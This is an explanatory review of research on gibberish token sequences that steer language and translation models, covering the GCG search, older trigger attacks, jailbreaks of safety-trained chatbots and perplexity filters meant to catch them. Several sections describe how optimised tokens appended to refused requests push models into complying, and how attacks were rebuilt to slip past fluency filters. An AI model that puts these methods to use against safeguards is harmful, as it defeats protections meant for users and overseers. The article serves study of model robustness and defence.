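# Why unnatural token sequences steer neural text models more easily than fluent text

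## What is an unnatural token sequence, and how is one found?

A neural text model, such as a translation system or a large language model, takes in text and produces text in response. People usually steer it with ordinary language, such as a question, but strings that look like gibberish can steer it too. To find one, a search program changes a string a little at a time until the model produces an output that the searcher chose in advance. If the program must also keep the string readable, it usually succeeds less often or needs more computation.

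An unnatural token sequence is one that a competent reader would not take for ordinary text or code, unlike fluent text, which reads as ordinary language.

### Tokens, training and perplexity

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a symbol, and every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(next token | tokens so far). To produce text, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

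Models get this ability from pretraining, in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next, over an enormous body of text. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) describes this text as filtered internet data, mostly readable natural language. It also contains a good deal that developers do not want a chatbot to repeat, so they add safety training, a later stage that teaches the model to refuse or avoid some outputs. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) observes that this works at least on the surface, since public chatbots decline plainly inappropriate requests made directly.

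Perplexity measures how unlikely a given model finds a text. For a text of n tokens it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)] )

If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the natural logarithms of those probabilities are about −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08. Their average is −1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or about 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had given equal probability to four possible tokens at each step. With probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/10,000 and 1/100,000, the same calculation gives a perplexity of 10,000.

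Real gibberish has even higher perplexity. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for prompts that made Llama 2 produce chosen sentences, then measured the prompts' perplexity. The averages, converted from logarithms, are about 60 for natural prompts, 124,000 for the working gibberish and 105,000 for random tokens. A model that gave equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would score 32,000, so Llama 2 assigned the working prompts a lower probability than uniform guessing would. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency, though, because one word repeated fifty times can score low and a good line of verse can score high.

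### A string about stars

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) states that several modern language models are more likely to provide information about star formation when given the string "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than when given the question "What leads to the creation of new stars?" It cites *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023), which prints the string with a few Cyrillic letters in the middle and reports a narrower measurement than this claim suggests.

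Melamed and colleagues collected 100 answers from Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, to the instruction "Describe the star formation process." They showed the answers to GPT-4, which proposed a question about new stars as a prompt that might have produced them. A search then started from that question and swapped tokens to make the 100 answers more probable, which turned the question into gibberish.

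The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how differently the model behaves under two prompts. Here it is the average log-probability that answers to the original instruction lose when another prompt replaces the instruction. Zero means identical behaviour. The gibberish scored 4.4, and the question it was derived from scored 16.3. If these figures use natural logarithms, a typical answer was about 80 times less probable after the gibberish than after the original instruction, and about 12 million times less probable after the question.

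That difference is large, but it reflects wording as much as content. A model could explain star formation well in reply to the question, but in sentences that the original instruction would seldom produce. The choice of question also matters a lot. "What is the star formation process?" scored 0.7, far better than the gibberish, so the string scores better than some plain questions but worse than others.

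The phrase "several models" also needs qualifying. Melamed and colleagues tested transfer, meaning whether a sequence works on a model it was not optimised for, but they report the results for 100 prompts together and not for this string. As the judge, GPT-4 gave the top mark to 75 of the 100 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 itself and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

### The search

Behind all such strings lies an optimisation problem. Fix a target output y, made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ. Then choose n prompt tokens x₁ to xₙ from the vocabulary so as to

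maximise log p(y₁ | x₁ … xₙ) + log p(y₂ | x₁ … xₙ, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x₁ … xₙ, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

The negative of this sum is the loss, which the search tries to minimise. The target can be harmless text. Rakotonirina and colleagues set n to 10 and used sentence endings that the open model Pythia-6.9B had produced after passages from Wikipedia. One target was "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The model had first written this after a natural lead-in that named a reviewer and a magazine. The search found ten tokens that had the same effect, including "Ryan", "184" and "critics". Zou and colleagues used the objective against safety training. They placed the optimised tokens after a request that a model would normally refuse, and took the opening words of a compliant reply as the target, expecting the model to continue complying after those words.

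A search cannot change one token into another gradually, as it can brighten a pixel, and there are far too many possible sequences to try them all. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method from Zou and colleagues, gets around this by combining a quick estimate with an exact check.

The estimate comes from a gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as the input changes. Each prompt token can be represented as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying this row by the table of all embeddings gives the token's embedding, the list of numbers the model would normally look up. *ADAPT* (2026) explains that one can take a gradient through a multiplication but not through a lookup. A single backward pass through the model therefore estimates, for every position and vocabulary entry, how the loss would change if that entry stood in that position.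 For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this covers 640,000 possible swaps.

For each position, the method keeps a shortlist of the entries with the most promising estimates. It then makes a batch of candidate prompts, each a copy of the current prompt with the token at one random position replaced by a random entry from that position's shortlist. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change. So the method runs the model on every candidate to compute its true loss. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the prompt for the next round, even if its loss is slightly higher than the old prompt's. Cherepanova and Zou started from 20 exclamation marks and ran 1,000 rounds. The method requires access to the model's internals, so someone using GCG against a closed commercial model has to find sequences on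 an open model and hope they also work on the closed one.

### Where the method came from

GCG combines older methods. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to pick single-character changes that would mislead a program sorting news items by topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the program's answer from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%. They also swapped whole words in film reviews, under rules meant to preserve meaning, but one or two swaps misled the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had judged correctly. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short sequence that would work on any input. Placing "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*,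 used the same kind of search to improve a model's performance. With "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each review, the fill-in-the-blank model RoBERTa judged sentiment correctly 91.4% of the time, against 85.2% with a hand-written phrase. AutoPrompt considers swaps at one position per step. Zou and colleagues considered swaps at every position, and the share of exact target strings they could draw out of Vicuna rose from 25% to 88%. *ADAPT* and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) have since drawn on GCG to study how models work inside.

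### Counting successes

Researchers often call such a search an attack, even when the target is harmless, and measure its results by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model produces the target output or the forbidden behaviour. This rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. In their question-answering tests, Wallace and colleagues counted only exact matches to the target answer. Cherepanova and Zou required the full target text to appear in the output, with random sampling turned off. Under that rule, they succeeded on 66% of Wikipedia sentences with Vicuna-7B and 40% with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

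Tests of safety training tend to use looser rules. Zou and colleagues got Vicuna to produce 88 of 100 harmful strings word for word. They succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful behaviours, a separate task that did not require the model to reproduce a fixed text. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an attempt counts as a success if the reply contains no phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a rambling reply that neither refuses nor helps would pass. Success rates are therefore comparable only when they are measured by the same rule.

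### Why the results are unreadable

The objective includes the probability of the target given the prompt but not the probability of the prompt itself, so it doesn't reward readability. A clear question and a string of code fragments score the same if they make the target equally likely. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gibberish to this omission and tests the effect of correcting it.

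Researchers took 371 quiz questions with their answers and searched for ten-token prompts that would make a small Llama model give each answer. With the usual objective, GCG produced many nonsense prompts that made the answer far more probable than the real question did. One of them, ending in "Trading driver", drew the reply "Sebastian Vettel", the target answer listed with a question about a Formula 1 race. The researchers then added the log-probability of the prompt to the objective. GCG still returned mostly gibberish when it started from random tokens. When it started from a fluent question, its prompts were much more fluent but made the answer less probable than the real question did. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026), which uses GCG to make passages harder to translate, also starts its search from real text, so its fluency constraints only have to keep the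 text grammatical.

The search procedure is thus part of the problem, because swapping one token at a time seldom turns noise into a sentence, even when the objective favours sentences. The lack of a readability term in the objective explains why a search can leave ordinary language, but not why doing so improves the score. Without that term, the objective would still select a readable prompt whenever one scored best.

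Four explanations compete to fill that gap:

- Without the rules of language the search has many more sequences to choose from, so the best one it finds is likely to score higher.
- Gibberish is off-distribution input, of a kind absent or very rare in training, so neither pretraining nor safety training has shaped the model's response to it.
- The sequences carry signals that models really use on ordinary text, such as a telling keyword or a familiar pair of adjacent tokens, in a form that people do not recognise.
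- Tokenization leaves weak spots, among them vocabulary entries that the model hardly met in training and unusual ways of splitting a familiar string.

All four explanations can be partly true at once. For example, searching more sequences helps only if some of the extra ones work, and those may work because training never covered them or because they contain a cue the model learned from normal text.

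## How much easier is steering with unnatural sequences than with fluent text?

"Easier" can mean three things. An unnatural sequence may work when no fluent one does. A search may find a working unnatural sequence in fewer steps or with less computing time. Or safeguards may be less effective against unnatural sequences, whether those safeguards are the model's own safety training or a separate filter that inspects prompts. Unnatural sequences can be easier in one sense but not another. For example, a working fluent string may exist that no current search can find, and a filter may catch gibberish that gets past safety training.

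Most experiments don't separate whether working strings exist from how hard they are to find. Researchers run a search, run it again while requiring readable text, and report how far the attack success rate drops. Finding one working string proves that such strings exist, but a failed search is much less conclusive because it may have been too weak to find one.

The comparison also needs a task that can't be done by asking in plain language. Anyone who wants a chatbot to print a harmless sentence can ask it to repeat the sentence, which takes less effort than any search through gibberish. But a safety-trained model may refuse a request, and a film-review classifier or an old dialogue model doesn't follow instructions. An attacker may also need one string that works when attached to text that someone else wrote.

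### Translation and dialogue systems

Early targeted attacks on text generators were aimed at small translation, summarisation and dialogue models. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) tried to force randomly chosen German words into the output of an English–German translator while changing as little of the English as possible. Their 500 test sentences averaged 11.5 words. Forcing one word always succeeded and took an average of 1.8 changed words. Forcing two succeeded on 91% of sentences, with 4 changes. Forcing three succeeded on 69.6%, with 5.3 changes, or nearly half of a typical sentence. To get "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") from a sentence about two men at a beach, the search replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes". "Hund" is the ordinary translation of "dog", so its appearance in the output needs little explanation.

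The search did not reward gibberish, and it penalised large changes, but the inputs still became stranger as it had to force more words into the output. On one set of news texts for a summarisation model, average perplexity rose from 102 for the original sentences to 160 with one word forced into the summary and 352 with two. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the sentences kept their original structure, which is hard to reconcile with a perplexity of 352. But careless word swaps would also raise perplexity, so the rise doesn't show that strangeness itself helped.

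He and Glass (2018) tested this more directly in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models* by running the same basic search with and without a fluency requirement. They trained dialogue models on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, telephone conversations and film subtitles. They then searched for inputs that would make the models produce 1,000 rude or threatening replies, such as "shut up". Like AutoPrompt, the search used gradients to shortlist swaps at one position at a time.

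A reply counted as a hit if the model assigned every word in it at least the average probability it assigned to words in genuine replies. For the fluent version, the input also had to be about as likely per word, under a separate language model, as ordinary sentences from the same source. With the network design that was easier to steer, this requirement cut the hit rate from 29.4% to 9.8% on film subtitles and from 16.7% to 10.2% on the Ubuntu chats.

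He and Glass also used a looser rule, under which only the reply's average word probability had to reach the threshold. The fluency requirement then reduced hits much less, from 73.5% to 60.8% on film subtitles and from 57.7% to 49.2% on the Ubuntu chats. On the subtitles, it removed about a sixth of the hits under the loose rule and two-thirds under the strict one, so the effect of the fluency requirement depends on how exactly the attacker needs to control the output.

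Their experiment also helps to show whether the search failed because no working input existed or because it missed one. The search found a working input for 82.8% of 500 replies that the Ubuntu model had already produced on test data, all of which were known to have one. When the model had to give a malicious reply as its top choice at every word, the same search found nothing for any of the 1,000 targets. It also failed on all 500 targets made of random common words, even under a relaxed threshold. Allowing ungrammatical inputs therefore did not give arbitrary control over these models. Because the search usually succeeded when a working input was known to exist, its failure on the 1,000 malicious targets is fair evidence that few of them were reachable from any input, fluent or not.

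Commercial translation systems were also a problem because outsiders could not inspect them. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, trained copies of the English–German services from Google, Bing and Systran on the services' own translations. They ran their searches on the copies, then tried the results on the real services.

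One attack made small edits to a normal sentence so that one word of its translation flipped to its opposite. This worked on 77% to 87.5% of sentences when tested on copies of the translation service, with changes to 10–13% of the tokens, and 12–23% of the successes also worked on the real service. Another attack searched for nonsense that would be translated as a chosen sentence. This worked on 88–91% of sentences on the copies, with changes to 29–37% of the tokens, and 11–17.5% of the successes also worked on the real service. Google translated one garbled string, containing the non-word "tobobombier", as the German for "I will bomb the country."

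Nonsense has a slightly higher success rate on the copies, but the two tasks are too different for this to mean much. The nonsense search started from a plain sentence that already produced the translation, then replaced tokens until just before the translation would change. This shows that the output can stay the same after much of the input is replaced, but not that nonsense can produce outputs that ordinary sentences can't.

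A side experiment shows that the effect of unnatural text depends largely on searching for the right sequence. When seven random tokens were added to sentences, Systran's translations still scored about 60 out of 100 for overlap with the originals. Adding seven copies of the German word "Siehe" ("see"), a sequence found by the search, lowered the score to 5.5.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, measured how much less effective strings that must work on any input become when they must also be readable. They compared their method with the trigger search that had produced "zoning tapping fiennes". That search swapped words freely, while theirs adjusted the random numbers that a generator turns into an English phrase, so it could find only phrases the generator would write. The search stayed close to its starting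 numbers because distant ones made the generator produce bad English.

The target was a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The readable trigger "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 27%, and an unconstrained trigger of the same length cut it to 15.5%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 8.6% with a readable trigger and to 2.9% with an unconstrained one. The readable triggers thus reduced accuracy by about 84% and 93% as much as the unconstrained ones. This small gap fits the pattern in the dialogue results, since switching a classifier between two labels requires much less than forcing a model to produce a whole sentence.

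### Filters and the price of avoiding rare text

GCG's strings often get past a chatbot's safety training, but their very high perplexity makes them easy to detect. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested a filter that rejects any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain request in a standard set of harmful requests. Without the filter, GCG succeeded on 79% of requests against Vicuna-7B, but none of its prompts passed the filter.

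The researchers then let the attacker adapt by adding perplexity to the loss:

loss = (1 − α) × target loss + α × perplexity loss

With α at 0.1, nearly every prompt passed a filter that averaged over the whole text, but only 20% passed one that checked it ten tokens at a time. At larger values of α, the success rate fell below that of the bare requests, because the search could not satisfy both terms at once. Shorter strings did better, with success rates of 52% for ten tokens and 32% for twenty at an α of 0.1. The researchers blamed weak search methods and left open whether a stronger one would succeed. Their filters also rejected up to about one in ten harmless prompts.

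Two years later, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, reached a different result with stronger searches and a simpler filter. They counted bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens, in one trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts. From the counts they estimated how likely token b is after token a:

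P(b | a) = (times b follows a + 1) / (times a occurs + vocabulary size)

The added 1 keeps unseen pairs from getting a probability of zero. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and computes the perplexity of the seven pairs inside it:

perplexity = (1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇))^(1/7)

It rejects the prompt if any window reaches 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass, and they confirmed the rate on a separate set of ordinary instructions.

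They tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests, and a language model judged whether the replies were actually harmful. Almost no prompts from the original versions of GCG and a random search passed the filter. The researchers then rebuilt all five attacks to accept only candidates that would pass. The rebuilt random search also drew its replacements from the 100,000 most common bigrams. Average success rates over the ten models were as follows:

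| Attack | How it builds the prompt | Original, no filter | Rebuilt to pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Tries random token swaps inside a hand-written template | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG | Swaps tokens with the help of gradients | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a readable opening with the help of a language model | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | Has a language model rewrite the request | 0.13 | 0.13 |
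| BEAST | Adds tokens that the attacked model finds likely | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last three attacks are designed to produce fluent text, so the filter made little difference to them. Even after the rebuild, random search beat all three on every model. GCG beat all three on six of the ten models, in one case by only 0.07 to 0.06. Random search's score comes partly from the template around its odd tokens, which is ordinary human writing. GCG is a cleaner comparison because it adds only the string it finds to the request. The filter reduced GCG's successes by about a seventh.

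Text that passes the filter can still be far from fluent, so this result does not show that requiring readability makes steering only slightly harder. The threshold is above 32,000, the score for uniform guessing over Llama 2's vocabulary, so the filter admits windows that are slightly less likely under its pair counts than under uniform guessing. Random tokens still usually fail, because an unseen pair that starts with a common token gets a tiny probability, about one in a million if the first token occurs a million times in the corpus. The filter therefore mostly blocks runs of pairs that almost nobody writes.

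A filter that looks only at pairs of neighbouring words also can't tell whether a passage makes sense. The string "at the end of the first time I was a new one is" means nothing, even though every pair in it is common.

A stricter filter made the random search succeed much less often. Boreiko and colleagues repeated the search on 50 requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using thresholds that rejected a larger share of natural text. It succeeded on 90% of these requests with no filter, 62% with the original threshold, and only about 25% when the filter passed just 95% of natural text. The drop from 0.89 to 0.82 is therefore the effect of avoiding only the very rarest pairs, averaged over models that differ a great deal. Requiring the sequences to resemble normal text lowers success more, at least on this model.

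Boreiko and colleagues also replaced the bigram filter with one that used Llama 2's own perplexity in short windows, much like the filter from 2023. The random search again succeeded on 62% of the same 50 requests, but it needed much more computation. The median amount was almost seven times that with no filter, whereas the bigram filter had raised it by about half. The increase was larger because a large model had to score the fluency of every candidate, while the bigram filter needs only a table lookup. The researchers argue that this sort of defence looks strong mainly because attacking it takes so much computation.

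Given these figures, the collapse in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reflects the weakness of the search more than a lack of fluent strings that work. A better method kept about two-thirds of its success against the same kind of filter, on a model with far stronger safety training than Vicuna. The comparison isn't exact, since the later search also had its template and a different threshold, but the 2023 result isn't evidence that low-perplexity attacks hardly exist.

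Boreiko and colleagues also ranked all bigrams by frequency and looked at where those in successful prompts fell. Against Llama 2, the original random search relied heavily on bigrams that never occur in the trillion tokens, while the rebuilt version shifted to common ones. Against the newer Llama 3.1, even the original search used mostly ordinary bigrams. Consistent with this, the filter lowered the random search's success rate by 19 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but by only one point on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

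The researchers suggest that Meta may have trained Llama 3.1 on adversarial prompts, which would have made it less sensitive to gibberish. This is a guess based on two models that differ in many other ways, including their tokenizers. If it is right, the training made gibberish less effective but did not prevent the attack, since random search without a filter still succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama 3.1, compared with 82% for Llama 2.

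### Low perplexity and human fluency

A search that minimises perplexity may find text that is predictable to a language model but seems unnatural to people. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the natural triggers from Song and colleagues had lower perplexity under the language model GPT-2 than the genuine sentences. Yet human raters called only 44% of texts containing the team's triggers natural, which is closer to the 23% for text with unconstrained triggers than to the 83% for genuine text.

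A stronger search exploits this disagreement more thoroughly. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) tried to make a descendant of GCG produce text that looks human. Their search could insert, delete and swap tokens, and it could lengthen the prompt. It took its candidates from a language model's predictions, so likely words came up more often, and its objective penalized perplexity. Llama 2 often began to comply and then refused, so the search tried to make the model behave like a copy that would answer harmful requests, rather than only produce a compliant opening.

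On a standard set of 520 harmful requests, the method succeeded on 99% with Vicuna-7B at an average perplexity of 13, 96% with Llama 2 at 33, and 93% with Llama 3 at 33. It also succeeded on 95% with the small model Phi-3, but at a perplexity of 287. For Llama 2, Thompson and Sklar list GCG at 56% with a perplexity above 100,000. The search with a fluency penalty therefore did better than an earlier search without one. The newer search also had a better objective and more freedom to edit, so the comparison shows how much the search method matters but can't isolate the effect of fluency.

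The low perplexities are also misleading. In these runs the attacked model alone scored the fluency of the text, and the resulting prompts often repeated the same tokens. One string that Thompson and Sklar print as an example of such failures had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama 2, well below the average of about 60 that Cherepanova and Zou measured for natural prompts with the same model. One reason is that after a few repetitions, a model assigns a high probability to the next one. Another is that a search strong enough to find strings that defeat safety training can also find strings that defeat the fluency score, including some that look like nonsense to a person but that the attacked model scores as normal text.

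Thompson and Sklar countered both problems by averaging perplexity over several models, since few unnatural strings score as fluent on two or three models at once, and by adding a penalty that grew with each repetition. They used this version for a harder task, finding a single prompt that worked on ten requests and three models together. The prompt succeeded on 88–90% of new requests to those models, with perplexities between 106 and 124. The run took 15 hours on one high-end graphics processor, although most of the improvement came in the first three hours. The single-request attacks had taken about 15 minutes each. Some of the extra time went toward making the prompt work on many requests, so only part of it can be attributed to better fluency.

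Even this prompt would not pass for something a person wrote. It opens with a long, dreamlike passage of run-on sentences about a storm, a hallway and distant galaxies, then makes the request, and ends with a jumble of broken formatting instructions. The attack depended more on the jumble, which reads less like English than the opening passage. Success on Llama 2 fell from 90% to 43% when the researchers removed the opening passage, and to 1% when they removed the jumble.

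Prompt length also matters. In Thompson and Sklar's tests, longer prompts achieved a better combination of attack strength and fluency, whereas in the 2023 filter experiment ten tokens worked better than twenty. This is probably because the search methods differed, since extra length offers more ways to meet both demands but helps only if the search can find them. Long prompts that began as random tokens also developed patches of English, French and Japanese, each fairly fluent by itself. The fluency penalty improved the text locally but left the whole incoherent, as the bigram filter also does. Starting from an empty prompt or from human writing avoided this problem. A stronger fluency penalty still weakened the attack, so the better search reduced the trade-off but did not remove it.

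### When a fluency requirement helps

On harmless tasks, making prompts more fluent can even improve results. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, searched for short prompts that would make GPT-2 better at classifying text. FluentPrompt, their method, minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for wrong labels and one for unlikely prompts. With ten-token prompts and a fluency weight of 0.003, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.9% on film reviews, from 75.3% to 86.4% on Amazon reviews and from 74.6% to 76.4% on news topics. They tried five weights and reported the best, which inflates the gains a little, but the gain on Amazon reviews is too large for that to explain.

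Most of these prompts were still unreadable. The requirement lowered typical perplexity on film reviews from about 940,000 to 19,000, and perplexity on the other two tasks ended at 34,000 and 25,000. Some five-token prompts were much more readable. On film reviews, the fragment "Kubrick, "The Shining" gave 87.5% accuracy with a perplexity of 13, while a gibberish prompt gave 87.6% with a perplexity above a million. The model scored 66.5% with no added prompt. For this task, a search can therefore find readable prompts that work about as well as gibberish.

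Requiring fluency does little to weaken prompts on this task, for several reasons. The prompt only has to shift the model's choice among a few labels, and nobody had trained GPT-2 to resist. The test also uses texts that were not used in the search. An unconstrained search may pick tokens that suit quirks of its training examples and fail on new ones, and a mild preference for likely text could reduce this problem. An attack on a single request doesn't get this benefit, because it only has to work on the request it was optimised for.

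Gibberish has its advantage in searches that swap tokens, but that doesn't make such searches the best way past safety training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, still judged gradient methods unreliable on language models and noted that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, found that a model trained to write attacks beat GCG on every version of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 where both could run, when each attack had a budget of 512 replies per request.

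## Does dropping the rules of language simply give the search more room?

The simplest explanation for the gap treats fluency as a constraint. Let f(x) be the score that a search tries to raise, such as the log-probability of the target output after the prompt x. Let S be the set of all sequences of n tokens, and F the set of fluent ones. Every member of F is also in S, so

highest f(x) in F ≤ highest f(x) in S

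The best fluent prompt can tie with the best prompt of any kind but can't beat it, because fluent prompts are a subset of all prompts. The same would be true of any other restriction, such as a ban on the letter "e".

The inequality gives the direction of the gap but not its size, which is zero if the best prompt happens to be a plain English question. It also compares true optima under a single score, whereas real searches stop well short of the optimum and researchers often judge the result by a different measure. A mild preference for fluent prompts can therefore improve accuracy, as Shi and colleagues found.

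### Atypical prompts for an ideal predictor

In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) replaced language with strings of zeros and ones, a case simple enough to check every possible prompt. In one experiment, each training string came from one of two biased coins, chosen with equal probability. One coin gives a 1 on 20% of flips and the other on 70%. The researchers looked for the prompt that would best make a predictor continue like the 70% coin. The best prompt was all ones, although a typical sample from that coin, such as seven ones and three zeros, would be a natural choice.

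The reason is that a 1 is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely under the 70% coin as under the other, while a 0 is only 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the 70% coin after each prompt are

seven ones and three zeros: 3.5⁷ × 0.375³ ≈ 339 to 1

ten ones: 3.5¹⁰ ≈ 276,000 to 1

This calculation uses an ideal predictor, which computes exact probabilities from the true training distribution, so neither a larger model nor more data could improve it. An atypical prompt can therefore be the best one even when training has no flaws, and Wenliang and colleagues expect some such effects to persist at any scale.

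The best prompt does only slightly better than the typical one, though, because odds of 339 to 1 already leave the wrong coin a probability of only 0.3%. Ten ones in a row also don't represent gibberish well. The 70% coin produces them only about 3% of the time, but every other particular string of ten flips is even less likely. Their closest match in text is a repeated word rather than a GCG string.

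In a second experiment, the researchers trained predictors on records of players of varying skill choosing between two slot-machine arms. They then searched for an eight-step record that would make a predictor play well on new machines. The best records mostly showed a player sticking with the arm that had paid out, with little exploration. Predictors given these records earned more than predictors given records of expert play, which had to be four times as long to produce the same earnings.

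### Counting the options

For real text, nobody can check every prompt, but we can estimate how many there are. A choice among N options carries log₂ N bits of information. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each free token carries about 15 bits, so 20 of them carry about 299 bits, or roughly 10⁹⁰ possible sequences.

There is no list of fluent sentences to count, so we estimate their number from perplexity, which works like the number of equally likely choices per token. Cherepanova and Zou measured an average perplexity of 60 for natural prompts, which gives roughly 60ⁿ typical passages of n tokens.

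| | Bits per token | Bits in 20 tokens | Number of 20-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens | 15.0 | 299 | about 10⁹⁰ |
| Fluent text at perplexity 60 | 5.9 | 118 | about 4 × 10³⁵ |

Dividing 299 by 5.9 gives 51, so fluent text needs about 51 tokens to offer as many options as 20 free ones.

This estimate makes two assumptions. The first is that 60ⁿ is a reasonable estimate of the number of fluent passages. The formula works best for long texts with stable statistics, and a prompt of 20 tokens is short. It also counts only typical text. A person will accept many sentences that are grammatical but surprising, so the true number could be larger.

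The second assumption, that all options are equally useful, is much weaker. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) define a meaning as a class of equivalent sentences, and 50 ways of asking for the same thing may well get much the same reply. Many gibberish strings are probably redundant too, since seven random tokens barely changed Systran's translations. A single fluent instruction to repeat a sentence can also be more useful than any number of odd tokens. The count measures how many prompts a search could try, but the share that do something useful may differ between fluent and unnatural prompts.

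Still, the number of possible prompts does limit control. If a model always picks its likeliest next token, each prompt leads to one output, so there can't be more reachable outputs than prompts. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to derive a bound for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, a prompt of a given length can put the network into only so many distinguishable states. The maximum output length a prompt can control therefore grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Past a certain output length, the share of possible outputs that at least one prompt can produce falls exponentially.

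In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) tested more directly whether control depends on the number of bits an attacker can choose. Fort gave a 70-million-parameter Pythia model 40 random tokens and tried to make it output one, two or four randomly chosen tokens next. The search replaced the first input tokens one after another, trying the whole vocabulary at each position. It needed to replace about 12 tokens to force one output token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four, or roughly eight per output token on average.

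Fort then let the attacker add any numbers to a token's embedding, so the result didn't have to match a real token. Each embedding in this model consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits in total, while the choice of a token carries about 16 bits. If only the number of bits mattered, controlling one embedding should determine about 525 times as much output as controlling one token. The measured ratio was about 200, so the prediction was too high by a factor of about 2.6, a small error for a theory that considers only the number of bits.

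Both of Fort's attacks were unnatural, so the result doesn't show that the bits in fluent text are equally useful. If they were, forcing one random token would take about 130 bits, which is eight unconstrained tokens or 22 fluent ones.

### What a short prompt can reach

In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, the reachable set is the set of outputs that some input can produce. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *What's the Magic Word?*. They place a prompt of at most k tokens before a fixed text x₀, and the model then generates the most likely next token at each step. An output is reachable if at least one such prompt produces it. The prompt may be any sequence of tokens, readable or not.

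The researchers tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B on Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, with a single token as the target and prompts of up to ten tokens. They chose targets in three ways:

- **The token that really came next in the passage.** The search reached it at least 97% of the time on every model. The smaller models faced 5,000 passages and Falcon-40B faced 500.
- **The 75 tokens that the model considered likeliest to come next.** The search reached at least 85% of these targets on every model. This is a rate over all pairs of passage and target, so some individual tokens may have been much harder to reach.
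- **A token drawn at random from the model's whole ranking.** On Falcon-7B, the search reached 46% of these.

The first result is the weakest evidence of control, even though it sounds the most impressive, because a passage normally makes its own next token fairly likely already. The random targets are a better test. Among those the search could reach, unlikely tokens needed prompts of about the same length as likely ones, and four prompt tokens or fewer were enough for some of the least likely tokens.

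The 46% is also close to Fort's result on a model a hundred times smaller, where half the attempts to force a random token succeeded with about 12 replacements. The searches and texts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the larger model was much harder to control.

All these figures are lower bounds, since a better search might reach more targets. When the targets were the tokens that actually came next in the text, the share of failures fell roughly exponentially as the prompt got longer.

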